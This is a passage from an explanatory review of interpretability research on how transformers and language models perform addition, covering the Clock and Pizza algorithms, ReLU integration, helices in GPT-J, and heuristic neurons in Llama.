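Removing the ten directions made the network worse than guessing. Removing everything else improved it very slightly, which makes it unlikely that the discarded parts contained a second method for getting the answer. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits clearly raised the loss, while removing any other frequency did no harm.

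These results identify the neurons' inputs and outputs. But the quadratic formulas are fits to the neurons' behaviour, and don't explain how a layer of neurons that can't multiply produces the products.

### Two algorithms on the same circles

Attention can multiply, because a head scales the information it copies by a weight that also depends on the prompt. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied what happens without this ability by training two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59. The one with normal attention learned the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which the paper calls the Clock. The other had constant attention, so it always copied equal amounts from both operands. It also learned to add and placed the numbers on circles, but it used the circles differently.

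The constant-attention network works with the midpoint between the operands' positions, which lies inside the circle:

$$\tfrac12(\cos\alpha+\cos\beta,\ \sin\alpha+\sin\beta)=\cos\tfrac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\left(\cos\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\right).$$

On the circle of period 10, the midpoint of 36 and 59 lies at 270°, and the midpoint of 41 and 54, which also add up to 95, lies opposite it at 90°. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre. These lines divide the disc into slices, so Zhong and colleagues called the algorithm the Pizza. To get the answer, the network has to double the midpoint's angle. After removing full turns, 270° and 90° both double to 180°. Zhong and colleagues showed that absolute values are enough for this, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every angle t.

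The Pizza's score for a candidate contains an extra factor:

$$\left|\cos\tfrac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\right|\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma).$$

For 36 and 59 on the circle of period 10, the factor is 0.59. For 35 and 60 it is zero, because they sit on opposite sides of the circle and their midpoint is the centre, which has no angle to double.

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the two algorithms apart. They measured how much the right answer's logit depends on the distance between the operands, on an index from 0 to 1 where lower values mean stronger dependence. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the normal one 0.85. They also compared how the logits respond to small changes in each operand's vector. A network that uses only the midpoint should respond to both operands in the same way, and the two responses were 99% similar in the constant-attention network and 33% similar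 in the normal one. They consider the distance index the better sign of a Pizza and use the second measure mainly to rule out a Clock.

When reduced to a single circle, the constant-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and the network failed completely at particular differences between a and b, as expected from the extra factor. With three circles it reached 91.4%, because pairs of numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another. The Clock network got every sum right with three circles.

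They also trained networks with intermediate amounts of attention. The networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as attention became stronger, and wider networks needed more attention to switch. Some networks seemed to use Pizza on some circles and Clock on others. So networks trained on the same task can add in different ways, and their answers alone don't show which algorithm they use.

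### How rectifiers double an angle

Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by running the neurons on every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out how the neurons produce this doubling. They studied the same kind of constant-attention network, with p = 59 and 512 neurons. Each neuron applies a rectifier (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

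Write s for half the sum of the operands' angles, (α+β)/2. Each neuron works mainly with one frequency and has a phase φ, an angle that training fixes. Its contribution comes about in three steps:

1. The neuron reads cos((α−β)/2) · cos(s+φ) from the midpoint.
2. The rectifier sets this to zero if it is negative.
3. The neuron adds to the logit of each candidate c an amount proportional to cos(γ+2φ).

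In the third step, the phase of each neuron's output weights is almost exactly twice the phase of its input weights. This discovery made the analysis possible.

A made-up layer of eight neurons, with phases spaced every 45° from 0° to 315°, shows why this works. For 36+59 on the circle of period 10, s is 270°, and only the neurons at 45°, 90° and 135° have a positive input. The table shows how much each one adds to the scores of three last digits.

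| Phase | Activation | Ends in 4 | Ends in 5 | Ends in 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.42 | −0.24 | 0 | +0.24 |
| 90° | 0.59 | +0.48 | +0.59 | +0.48 |
| 135° | 0.42 | +0.24 | 0 | −0.24 |
| Total | | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.48 |

Two of the three active neurons push hardest towards wrong answers, the one at 45° towards 7 and 8 and the one at 135° towards 2 and 3. Their errors cancel, and the layer chooses 5. Switching off the neuron at 45° moves the peak from 180° to about 145°, so the layer would choose 4. With 100 evenly spread neurons, losing any one of them moves the peak by about 4° at most, which is too little to change the answer because neighbouring digits are 36° apart.

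As the number of neurons grows, the sum over phases approaches an integral, and the integral has an exact value:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}[\cos(s+\phi)]\cos(\gamma+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac23\cos(2s-\gamma)=\tfrac23\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma).$$

To see this, substitute θ = s+φ. The rectifier leaves only the range where cos θ is positive, from −π/2 to π/2, and the other factor becomes cos((γ−2s)+2θ). This expands to cos(γ−2s) cos 2θ − sin(γ−2s) sin 2θ. The sine part cancels between positive and negative θ, which leaves

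$$\cos(\gamma-2s)\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\cos\theta\cos2\theta\,d\theta=\tfrac23\cos(\gamma-2s).$$

Without the rectifier, θ would run over the whole circle and the integral would be zero. The doubling therefore happens because each neuron outputs zero on half of the circle. Yip and colleagues describe the layer as doing numerical integration, with each neuron supplying one rectangle under the curve.

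The factor cos((α−β)/2) is the same for every neuron of a given frequency, so its absolute value can be taken outside the rectifier and multiplies the whole integral. Its sign doesn't matter, because moving φ by half a turn reverses the sign of cos(s+φ) but leaves cos(γ+2φ) unchanged. The logits therefore have the Pizza form, |cos((α−β)/2)| cos(α+β−γ), summed over the frequencies. The main network used frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. Like the Clock, it needs several to separate the right answer from its neighbours. It also needs them because each frequency contributes almost nothing to the logits when the operands are on opposite sides of its circle.

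When Yip and colleagues fitted the network's actual logits, however, the Clock formula explained 98% of the variation and the Pizza formula 86%. They traced the difference to almost every neuron also responding, more weakly, to twice its main frequency, which adds a term proportional to −cos(α−β) cos(α+β−γ). When the operands are opposite each other on the circle, cos(α−β) is −1, so this term favours the right answer exactly where the main signal vanishes. Zhong and colleagues had also noticed the doubled frequencies, as extra circles accompanying the main ones. Some of their tests isolated a single circle, which removes its companion, and this probably explains why the Pizza formula fitted so well in those tests.

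### Checking the explanation without running every input

Yip and colleagues judge an explanation by how much computation it takes to verify. Without an explanation, checking what the layer does requires running all 3,481 pairs through 512 neurons, about 1.8 million activations. The integral account describes each neuron with a frequency, a phase and a weight, and a single pass over these numbers gives a guarantee that covers every input.

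The curve being integrated never has a slope steeper than 2, whatever a, b and c are. This limits the area between each rectangle and the curve, and the limit depends on the rectangle's width and on where the neuron's phase falls. Adding up these limits, plus a small allowance for output phases that aren't exactly double the input phases, gives a guaranteed bound on the total error. The table lists this bound as a share of the integral's average size.

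| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error, from running every input | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Guaranteed limit, from the explanation | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The limits are below 1, which is the limit anyone could get by claiming that the integral is always zero, so the explanation is somewhat informative. But they are roughly 10 to 16 times larger than the real errors, because the method assumes the worst possible error for every rectangle, while in reality many errors cancel. Yip and colleagues don't know how to count the cancellation efficiently. The phases are also unevenly spaced. The gaps between neighbouring phases vary almost as much as their average size, as they would if the phases were scattered at random, and evenly spaced neurons would allow a tighter limit.

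The guarantee also covers only part of the network. A rectifier is the sum of x/2 and |x|/2, and the bound applies to the |x|/2 part because the x/2 part integrates to zero. Yip and colleagues handle the x/2 part separately, as a linear function. They still lack a bound on the complete logits that includes every smaller term, so they haven't proved from the explanation alone that the network adds correctly.

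They trained 151 networks from different random starts to see how common the pattern is. In 100 of them, every neuron read and wrote at the same main frequency, and in 78 of those 100, the doubled phases also held closely at all frequencies. The complete pattern therefore appeared in about half of the networks, even though all had the same design and task.

### Small networks in 2026

Later studies have used these networks to ask other questions, and in doing so have tested the circular account in new settings. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on addition modulo 59 in which the operands could be variables. Given "b=17" and "b+19", for example, it had to answer 36. The second attention layer finds the number assigned to each variable and copies it to the last position, where the neurons add. The vector that reached the neurons was almost the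 same whether the prompt gave the numbers directly or through variables, and it was close to a plain sum of one contribution from each operand. When the researchers passed only that sum through the neurons and the output layer, the result was right for 99.94% of all pairs.

So a single adding module handles both kinds of prompt, and the network learned it before learning to look up variables. Exoo and colleagues report that the neurons' inputs are sums of two cosines, one for each operand, as the circular account predicts, though they show this match for only one neuron. They don't classify the module as a Clock or a Pizza, but it is more like the constant-attention networks because it receives a plain sum of the operands.

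Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, trained networks like the one Nanda and colleagues studied on two invented "languages" with separate tokens for the same 113 numbers. To confirm that the networks still added on circles, they broke the neurons' activations for each language into waves over all pairs of operands and picked the five strongest frequencies that followed the sum (or the difference, where the task was subtraction). When they kept only the average activation and these five components, average accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% in every training condition. Removing only these components lowered accuracy by about 99 percentage points.

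The result held across 100 networks, 20 for each of five combinations of tasks. But Riemenschneider and Frank selected networks that had reached 98% accuracy, and in one condition they had to train 72 to find 20. Their test also doesn't show that the two languages use the same frequencies or the same complete circuit.

Their main finding explains why the frequencies in these networks look arbitrary. Multiplying every number by the same constant modulo 113 keeps all the sums correct, so addition alone can't determine which number goes where on a circle. In networks trained only on addition, the two languages shared the same few directions for answers but arranged the numbers differently within them. Reading one language's answer with the other's output tokens gave the right number 1.1% of the time, barely above chance. Also training the networks on "which number is larger?" brought the two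 arrangements much closer together.

Networks that work with images instead of tokens can also use the circular method. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a diffusion model (a type of image generator) trained to add numbers shown as pictures combines periodic features through the angle-addition identities.

### From small networks to language models

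In the 151 networks that Yip and colleagues trained, the main frequencies were spread roughly evenly over all possible values, whereas language models favour the periods 2, 5 and 10. When p is prime, every circle gives each number its own place, so any one circle contains the whole answer, unlike the short-period circles of a language model. A model that added only on circles of period 100 or less would also confuse 129 with 29, a problem that never arises in modular addition.

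The small networks also have an easier task, because all their neurons can specialise in addition and their designers left out features of language models that complicate the mathematics, such as the rescaling of vectors between layers. Llama's neurons, which multiply two readings instead of applying a simple rectifier, might form products of cosines and sines directly. However, Yip and colleagues derive the integral's peak at the right answer for a broad class of neuron responses, not just the rectifier. Only the factor that depends on the distance between the operands changes.

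By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged numbers in circles, and for networks with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. The others learned lines or more complicated curves that nobody has fully explained. Pre-trained language models do have circles, but these results suggest that a model with 28 or 32 layers may not learn everything a one-layer network does.

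Analysing a network in this way also requires a great deal of skilled labour. Nanda and colleagues and Yip and colleagues both say their methods would need automation to work at a larger scale. Finding circles in GPT-J or Llama doesn't show how the model adds, because the Clock and Pizza algorithms start from the same circles and differ only in what the network does next.

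## Adding by rotation in GPT-J, Pythia and Llama

Kantamneni and Tegmark claim that pre-trained language models add with the Clock algorithm, as some small networks do. On their account, a model computes 36 + 59 by adding the angles of the two numbers' helices on every circle. This gives the helix for 95, which later layers convert into the answer. They found some evidence for this in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, but traced the computation through individual heads, layers and neurons only in GPT-J, whose neurons are simpler than Llama's.

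All three models can add two numbers from 0 to 99, though the accuracy of the two older ones depends heavily on the prompt. Kantamneni and Tegmark put a short instruction before each sum, such as "Output ONLY a number." Mamidanna and colleagues used numbers from 0 to 100 and gave no instruction.

| Model | Accuracy with an instruction | Accuracy on the bare sum |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 80.5% | 55.9% |
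| Pythia-6.9B | 77.2% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.0% | 95.3% |

So the Clock account describes how GPT-J adds when the prompt helps it.

### Four stages in GPT-J

GPT-J has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Kantamneni and Tegmark divide its work on "36+59=" into four stages:

1. The model represents 36 and 59 as helices at their own positions.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the "=" position.
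3. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for 95.
4. Feed-forward layers 19 to 27, with a few heads, turn that helix into logits.

The helix fit at the operands supports the first stage. For the other stages, they fitted the vector at "=" in the same way, as a sum of three helices for a, b and a+b. They then patched the fitted vectors into runs on altered sums. The helix for a+b has only nine terms, but on its own it restored more of the right answer's logit at some layers than the first 27 principal components of the real vector. By those layers, much of what GPT-J uses at "=" must be a representation of 95 in the same form as those of the operands.

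To find the order of the stages, they separated each component's direct effect from its indirect effect. Activation patching gives the total effect, measured as the rise in the logit of the right answer. Path patching repeats the swap but passes the new output only to the final logits, while later components still receive the old one. The remaining rise is the direct effect, and the rest of the total is indirect. A layer that builds the helix for 95 should have a mostly indirect effect, because later layers still have to read the helix. The layers that read it should affect the logits directly.

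### Twenty heads

GPT-J has 448 attention heads. Patching 17 of them together at the last position gave 80% of the effect of patching all 448, and Kantamneni and Tegmark rounded the set up to 20, which gave 83.9%. They expected a head either to bring the operands in or to send the answer out, so they gave each head a score for both jobs:

$$c_{a,b}=\left(1-\frac{D}{E}\right)\frac{R(a,b)}{R(a,b,a+b)},\qquad c_{a+b}=\frac{D}{E}\cdot\frac{R(a+b)}{R(a,b,a+b)}.$$

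Here $E$ is the head's total effect, $D$ is its direct effect, and $R$ is the effect that remains when a fit using the helices in brackets replaces the head's output. For example, a hypothetical head might have a total effect of 2.0 and a direct effect of 0.2, with the two operand helices working 80% as well as all three together. Its score for bringing in operands is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and its score for sending out the answer is at most about 0.1, so it counts as an operand head.

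Heads that scored low for both jobs counted as mixed. Kantamneni and Tegmark then restricted every other head to its labeled job. Operand heads could output only the helices for a and b, and answer heads could output only the helix for a+b, which went straight to the logits. With four of the 20 heads counted as mixed, the set kept almost 80% of its effect.

| Type | Heads | Layers | Attend mostly to | Output |
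|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operand | 11 | 9–14, with two more in 16 and 18 | the two numbers | helices for a and b, mainly to feed-forward layers |
| Mixed | 4 | 15–18 | the two numbers and the last position | all three helices, to feed-forward layers |
| Answer | 5 | 24–26, with one more in 19 | the last position | the helix for a+b, to the logits |

Only the mixed heads could help build the helix for a+b, and they don't seem to contribute much. When Kantamneni and Tegmark allowed no mixed heads, the 20 heads still kept 70% of their effect. The feed-forward layers must therefore do most of the adding.

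Mamidanna and colleagues tested when the copying happens using their stripped-down models. In GPT-J, they replaced layers 0 to 8 with averages and let the last position take information from the others only in layers 9 to 16. The model still gave 64.7% of the answers it normally gets right. Pythia, with a window from layer 9 to layer 15, gave 62.0%. Both models did badly if the copying started later than about layer 11. This agrees well with operand heads beginning at layer 9, even though the method makes no use of helices. Part of GPT-J's loss may come from an operand head in layer 18, after the window has closed. The layer numbers in the four stages apply only to GPT-J, since Llama copies in layers 15 and 16.

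### Eleven feed-forward layers

Patching 11 of the 28 feed-forward layers (14 to 27, except 15, 24 and 25) at the last position gave 95% of the effect of patching all 28. For each of the 11, Kantamneni and Tegmark measured how much of its effect remained when they replaced its output with the fitted helix for a+b, and what share of its effect was direct.

From layer 14 to layer 18, the helix for a+b fits each layer's output increasingly well, and most of the effect is indirect. At layer 19 the fit starts to worsen and the direct share rises. The fit depends on the shape of a layer's output, while the direct share depends on where its effect goes, so the fact that both change at the same layer is some evidence that what the layers do changes there. The sum also seems to be built over several layers, since no single layer turns the helices for a and b into a finished helix for a+b.

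### Neurons and a formula for their inputs

GPT-J has 458,752 feed-forward neurons, too many to patch one by one, so Kantamneni and Tegmark estimated each neuron's effect by attribution patching. This method multiplies the difference in a neuron's activation between two runs by the gradient, the rate at which the logit changes with that activation. They used these estimates to choose the 4,587 neurons, 1% of the total, that are enough for 80% of the prompts when all the others stay at their averages. Almost three quarters of these neurons are in the 11 feed-forward layers.

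Setting some of the remaining neurons to their mean values raised the right answer's logit on average but lowered accuracy, so the choice of measure matters. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that a few prompts gained a lot while others gained nothing. They didn't investigate further, and they chose their cutoff by accuracy.

They then turned to each neuron's input, the single number that it computes from the residual stream before applying its nonlinear function. Plotted over all the sums, this number rises and falls in waves, and the commonest periods in a+b are 2, 5, 10 and 100. They therefore fitted the input of every top neuron with one formula:

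$$N(a,b)=\sum_{t\in\{a,\,b,\,a+b\}}\left[c_t\,t+\sum_{T\in\{2,5,10,100\}}c_{Tt}\cos\frac{2\pi(t-d_{Tt})}{T}\right].$$

Each of a, b and a+b contributes a straight-line term of slope $c_t$ and four waves. Each wave has height $c_{Tt}$ and peaks at $t = d_{Tt}$. In total, 27 fitted numbers per neuron have to describe its input on 10,000 sums. For example, an invented neuron might have a single large term, a wave in a+b of period 10 that peaks at 5. Its input would be at its maximum when the sum ends in 5, as in 36+59, 41+54 or 12+13. It would be at 81% of the maximum for 36+58 and at its minimum for 36+54.

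Putting the formula's values into the model in place of the real inputs, with all other neurons at their averages, gave roughly 75% of the performance that the real inputs gave. Neurons with larger effects were also easier to fit. The split at layer 19 also appears in the neurons. The terms in a and b matter most to the fits before that layer, while after it the terms in a+b matter most and the neurons write to the logits directly. About 700 neurons are enough for 80% of the direct effect of the whole set, and 84% of them come after layer 18.

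The 75% is good evidence that GPT-J's important neurons read from the helices, but much weaker evidence about how they compute with them. A neuron's input is a weighted sum of the coordinates of the vector at "=", so if that vector is close to a sum of three helices, every neuron's input must be close to the formula, whatever the neuron does next. In the experiment, the model's own nonlinear functions and writing directions still did everything after the input.

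### Reading 95 off the circles

The last stage is the easiest to work through by hand, because the small networks' scoring rule carries over. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of a small transformer trained on modular multiplication, also gives each circle a weight $A_T$:

$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_T A_T\cos\frac{2\pi(a+b-c)}{T}.$$

The table applies this rule to 36+59, using the four circles of the helix with every weight set to 1. GPT-J's real weights are different, so the table only illustrates the rule.

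| Candidate | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 94 or 96 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.998 | 1.12 |
| 93 or 97 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 90 or 100 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 85 or 105 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 45 or 145 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 195 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

With the circle of period 100 alone, 95 scores only 0.002 higher than 94. With all four circles, the gap is 2.88, of which the circle of period 2 contributes 2. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an account of addition in Llama by the interpretability company Goodfire, suggests the same reason for the circle of period 2, but calls the question partly open.

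The circles of period 2, 5 and 10 do not distinguish 95 from 85, because the two numbers differ by 10, which is a whole number of turns on each circle. The entire margin of 0.19 therefore comes from the circle of period 100. If these scores were logits, 95 would be about 18 times as probable as 94 but only 1.2 times as probable as 85. A model can widen the margin over 85 by giving the circle of period 100 more weight.

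The numbers 95 and 195 are at the same place on all four circles, so the circles alone can't separate them. Both are possible answers, since sums of two numbers below 100 go up to 198. The straight-line part of the helix could separate them. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that many of the neurons with large direct effects raise and lower the scores of number tokens with a period of 200, possibly to distinguish answers below 100 from those above. On a circle of period 200, 95 and 195 are on opposite sides.

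GPT-J's mistakes look much like this example would suggest. In more than half of the sums it gets wrong, its answer is still a number. Of these wrong numbers, 45.7% are exactly 10 too low and 27.9% are exactly 10 too high. An answer of 85 for 36+59 could also come from forgetting to carry the 1, but then answers that are 10 too low should be more common when the units digits add up to 10 or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested for this and found no significant difference. They take the carrying explanation as refuted, which is a little strong for a test that only failed to find an effect.

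They attribute the errors to the readout instead. When they broke GPT-J's final logits for the numbers 0 to 198 into waves, the strongest wave most often had a period of 10, so the model also favours answers 10 away from the right one. The logits also usually fall as the numbers get larger, which favours smaller answers. If, in the worked example, the logit fell by 0.01 for each increase of 1 in the candidate answer, the margin of 95 over 85 would shrink from 0.19 to 0.09, while the margin over 105 would grow to 0.29. This would explain why GPT-J's answers are more often too low than too high, and why it does worse on larger operands.

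If imprecise circles cause the errors, making the circles more precise should reduce them. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) reports that strengthening the wave structure inside models can reduce their arithmetic errors, though this doesn't show whether the errors arise in the readout or earlier.

The real readout is also more complicated than a sum of cosines. When a neuron reads mainly from the circle of period 10, its effect on the scores of the number tokens often has a period of 10 too, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found that simple trigonometric functions describe these effects poorly.

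### Is it the Clock?

The biggest gap in the explanation is in the third stage, where two helices become one. The straight-line part is simple, because adding the vectors for 36 and 59 already adds their positions on the line. The circles need products such as cos α cos β, which a GPT-J neuron can't compute directly but can produce through its nonlinear function. If a neuron reads x = cos α + cos β and responds roughly like x², its output contains the term 2 cos α cos β. Kantamneni and Tegmark suppose that the model uses the angle-addition identities in some such way, but they couldn't isolate the step. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) go further in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, counting Kantamneni and Tegmark's paper among those that describe the geometry of numbers without showing how a model computes with it. That criticism is fair for this step, but it seems too harsh on the work with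 heads and layers.

The gap matters because the helix for 95 is weak evidence of how the model computed it. GPT-J represents numbers as helices, so any method that arrives at 95, including a stored table, could leave that helix at the "=" position. The gradual build-up over layers 14 to 18, from neurons whose inputs follow waves in a and b, makes a table unlikely but doesn't rule out the Pizza algorithm. To distinguish Pizza from rotation in GPT-J, researchers would have to check whether the right answer's logit depends on the distance between the operands, as it does in small Pizza networks. Partial rules are a third possibility, since a neuron that responds whenever the first number ends in 6 also has an input of period 10 in a.

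*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) points to evidence that even frontier models have difficulty with carries. Because carrying is essential to addition, the paper questions whether the addition circuits found so far are unique and faithful to what models do, or only incidental to it. The argument from carries is weak for two-digit sums, because rotation needs no separate carrying step. For example, the angles of 36 and 59 on the circle of period 100 add up to the angle of 95, so the tens digit is 9, although 3+5 is 8. Carries become a problem for the Clock when a number is too long for one token. The doubt about uniqueness is harder to answer, because many methods fit the same measurements.

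The evidence is also weaker outside GPT-J. For Pythia, it consists mainly of good helix fits at the operands and at the last position. For Llama 3.1 8B, the fit at the operands is good, but Kantamneni and Tegmark call the helix for a+b a "considerably worse" description of the vectors at the last position. They attribute this to Llama's gated neurons and suggest that such neurons favour other ways of adding. They didn't test this, and gated neurons might just as well make the Clock easier, because they can multiply. They also note that the important neurons Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B respond in patterns unlike those in GPT-J.

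Kantamneni and Tegmark state firmly in their abstract that all three models compute addition with the Clock. They are more careful when discussing limits, where they allow that the Clock may be one method in an ensemble and that models of other sizes may learn something else. Gemma 2 9B, for example, would need further steps just to assemble 36 from its digits. In their summary of the work, they consider it likely that language models combine several algorithms.

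## Neurons as many partial rules

Kantamneni and Tegmark began with the geometry of the number vectors and then looked for neurons that could combine them. A few months earlier, Nikankin and colleagues had started with the neurons. They recorded when each important neuron fires and which answers it makes more likely, and concluded that the models have no single method for arithmetic. In their account, Llama completes "36+59=" with 95 because the sum satisfies many simple numerical rules, and the neurons that implement these rules each raise the logit of 95 a little.

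### Four models and 200 neurons per layer

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Every prompt had four tokens: a number from 0 to 300, an operator, another number from 0 to 300 and an equals sign. They left out instructions and worked examples so that the circuit would contain only parts that do arithmetic. Without them, both Llama models got 97% of the additions right, but the older Pythia and GPT-J got only 30% and 23%. Because the researchers kept only prompts that the model answered correctly, their account of GPT-J covers less than a quarter of these sums.

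To study the feed-forward layers of their Llama-3-8B circuit, which has an average faithfulness of 0.96, they patched one neuron at a time at the "=" position and averaged its effect over the prompts. A few neurons had large effects and most had almost none. They then kept the 200 highest-ranked neurons in each of the 16 layers from layer 16 on and fixed the other neurons in those layers at their average activations. Faithfulness stayed high. That makes 3,200 neurons per operation, but the total covers only the layers where the answer forms, and they left every neuron in the earlier layers unchanged.

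The four operations rely on partly different neurons. The paper reports that roughly 45% of each operation's important neurons are unique to it, which seems too high. The figure rests on an average overlap of 54% between the lists for two operations, where overlap is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 3,200 neurons with that overlap share about 2,240, so only about 30% of each list is missing from the other. The share of addition's important neurons that matter for none of the other three operations should therefore be at most about 30%.

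### What a rule neuron reads and writes

Nikankin and colleagues treat each neuron as an entry in a memory, with its reading direction as the key and its writing direction as the value.

To find out which numbers match a neuron's key, they ran the prompts for one operation and plotted the neuron's activation on a grid, with one operand along each side. Many grids showed patterns a person can name. Stripes parallel to one side mean that the activation depends on only one operand. Diagonal stripes mean that it depends on the sum, because all pairs with the same sum lie on one diagonal. To read the value, they used the logit lens, which compares the neuron's writing direction with the output direction for each number token, and listed the highest-scoring tokens.

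One neuron in layer 31 of Llama-3-8B activates when the sum is around 250, and the ten number tokens it promotes most are 250 to 259. The paper calls this a direct heuristic, because the neuron's activation depends on both operands and it promotes answers that match.

An indirect heuristic responds to a single operand, and its output often doesn't favour any sensible answer. For example, a neuron in layer 16 responds when the operands are small, but the tokens it raises most include 922, 169 and 41, which have no obvious connection. The paper's labels for it are a first number between 0 and 50, a first number between 0 and 100, and a second number between 0 and 100, and 36+59 fits all three. Such a neuron probably affects the answer through later neurons that take its output as input. If so, the rules are more like a graph, in which some feed into others, than an unconnected collection.

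### Five types of rule

After looking through many grids, the researchers settled on five types of rule. The table gives a real neuron from Llama-3-8B for each.

| Type | The neuron responds when | Example | Does 36+59=95 fit such a rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | an operand or the answer lies in a certain interval | subtractions with answers from 150 to 180 (layer 24) | yes: 95 lies between 90 and 100 |
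| Remainder | an operand or the answer leaves a certain remainder | additions where an operand leaves 2 after division by 5 (layer 17) | yes: 95 leaves 0 after division by 5 |
| Digit pattern | certain digits stand in certain places | sums with 6 as the tens digit (layer 31) | yes: 95 ends in 5 |
| Equal operands | both operands are the same | a number minus itself, which favours 0 (layer 30) | no |
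| Several answers | the answer is one of two to four unrelated numbers (division only) | quotients of 1, 2, 7 or 8 (layer 24) | no |

Most types come in many versions. The remainder rules cover division by 2 to 9, 11, 13 and 15, which makes 83 possible remainders for each operand and for the answer. Division by 10 is missing because the last digit already counts as a digit pattern. Some are rules that few people would use. For example, a multiplication neuron in layer 30 responds to multiples of 13, and the ten number tokens it raises most, which range from 364 to 975, are all multiples of 13.

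Remainders alone could identify an answer. For example, 95 is the only whole number below 455 that leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 5, 4 when divided by 7 and 4 when divided by 13, so no neuron has to respond to 95 in particular.

### Matching neurons to rules

The researchers used an automatic procedure to assign rules to neurons. An example with simple figures is the rule "the sum ends in 5" applied to the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

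1. Record the neuron's activation on every sum.
2. If the rule is about the answer, multiply each activation by the score that the neuron's writing direction gives to the right answer. For 36+59, this product measures how much the neuron directly helps 95.
3. List all the sums that fit the rule. Here there are 1,000.
4. List the 1,000 sums with the highest values from step 2, or from step 1 if the rule is about an operand.
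5. Divide the number of sums on both lists by 1,000. If the result reaches 0.6, the neuron gets the label "ends in 5".

A neuron can get any number of labels. This procedure gave at least one to 91% of the 3,200 important neurons for each operation. The researchers found no pattern in the remaining 9%, nearly 300 neurons per operation, although these also have large effects on the answer. The researchers acknowledge that these neurons may follow rules that nobody has recognised.

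There was no correct labelling to check against, so they chose the threshold of 0.6 by estimating false matches and missed matches by hand. A neuron that fired at random would score about 0.1 on "the sum ends in 5", because a tenth of sums do, but about 0.5 on "the first number is even". A score of 0.6 is therefore much stronger evidence for a narrow rule than for a broad one. The paper doesn't give the share of unimportant neurons that pass the same test, which would make the 91% easier to judge.

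The researchers chose the types themselves, and they list this human bias as a limitation. Some labels fit only loosely. One subtraction neuron is labelled "the answer is divisible by 8", but the ten number tokens it raises most are all divisible by 16, and eight of them by 48. The layer-31 neuron that favours 250 to 259 has three labels: sums from 240 to 270, sums from 250 to 300, and sums with 5 as the tens digit. All three describe the same pattern, and each is broader than what the neuron does.

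Naganna and colleagues applied the same procedure and threshold to 784 neurons in Llama-3-8B that matter for addition whether the sum appears in symbols, in words or in Python code. Only 594 of them, or 76%, got a label. For symbolic sums, the counts add up to more than 2,000 labels, at least three per labelled neuron:

- 808 for digit patterns in the sum
- 596 for remainders of the sum
- 387 for ranges of the sum
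- more than 200 for digit patterns in an operand
- 167 for ranges of an operand
- smaller numbers for the other kinds.

There are more digit-pattern labels than labelled neurons, so some neurons must have more than one such label. The number of labels is therefore a poor measure of how many separate rules the model uses. The share of labelled neurons may be lower because Naganna and colleagues selected neurons differently, keeping only those that ranked highly in all three formats. Still, the lower share suggests that the 91% isn't a fixed property of Llama's addition neurons.

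### Switching the rules off

Nikankin and colleagues then tested whether the labels predict what happens when the neurons are removed. In both ablation experiments, they set the chosen neurons' activations to zero.

In one experiment, researchers switched off all the neurons with a given label and compared accuracy on 100 prompts that fit the rule with accuracy on 100 that don't. For the rule "the sum ends in 5", 36+59 fits and 36+58 doesn't. Accuracy on the fitting prompts fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%. For most rules, it fell less on the other prompts. This is a good comparison because the same neurons are off for both groups, so general damage to the model should hurt both.

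Still, the model answered about two thirds of the fitting prompts correctly after losing a whole rule. The researchers give two reasons. Each prompt fits several rules, so neurons for sums between 90 and 100 would still support the answer to 36+59. The labels also have imperfect recall, meaning that a neuron may not activate on some prompts that fit its rule. The threshold allows this, since a neuron can be labeled "ends in 5" even if 400 of the 1,000 sums that end in 5 aren't among its strongest.

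The other experiment started from individual prompts. For each prompt the model got right, the researchers collected all the rules the prompt fits. For 36+59, these would include "the first number is even" as well as rules about the sum, 95. They switched off the neurons that matched these rules best, up to a set number, and checked whether the answer changed. For comparison, they switched off the same number of randomly chosen neurons whose rules the prompt doesn't fit. In all four models, accuracy fell much further when they switched off the neurons with fitting rules.

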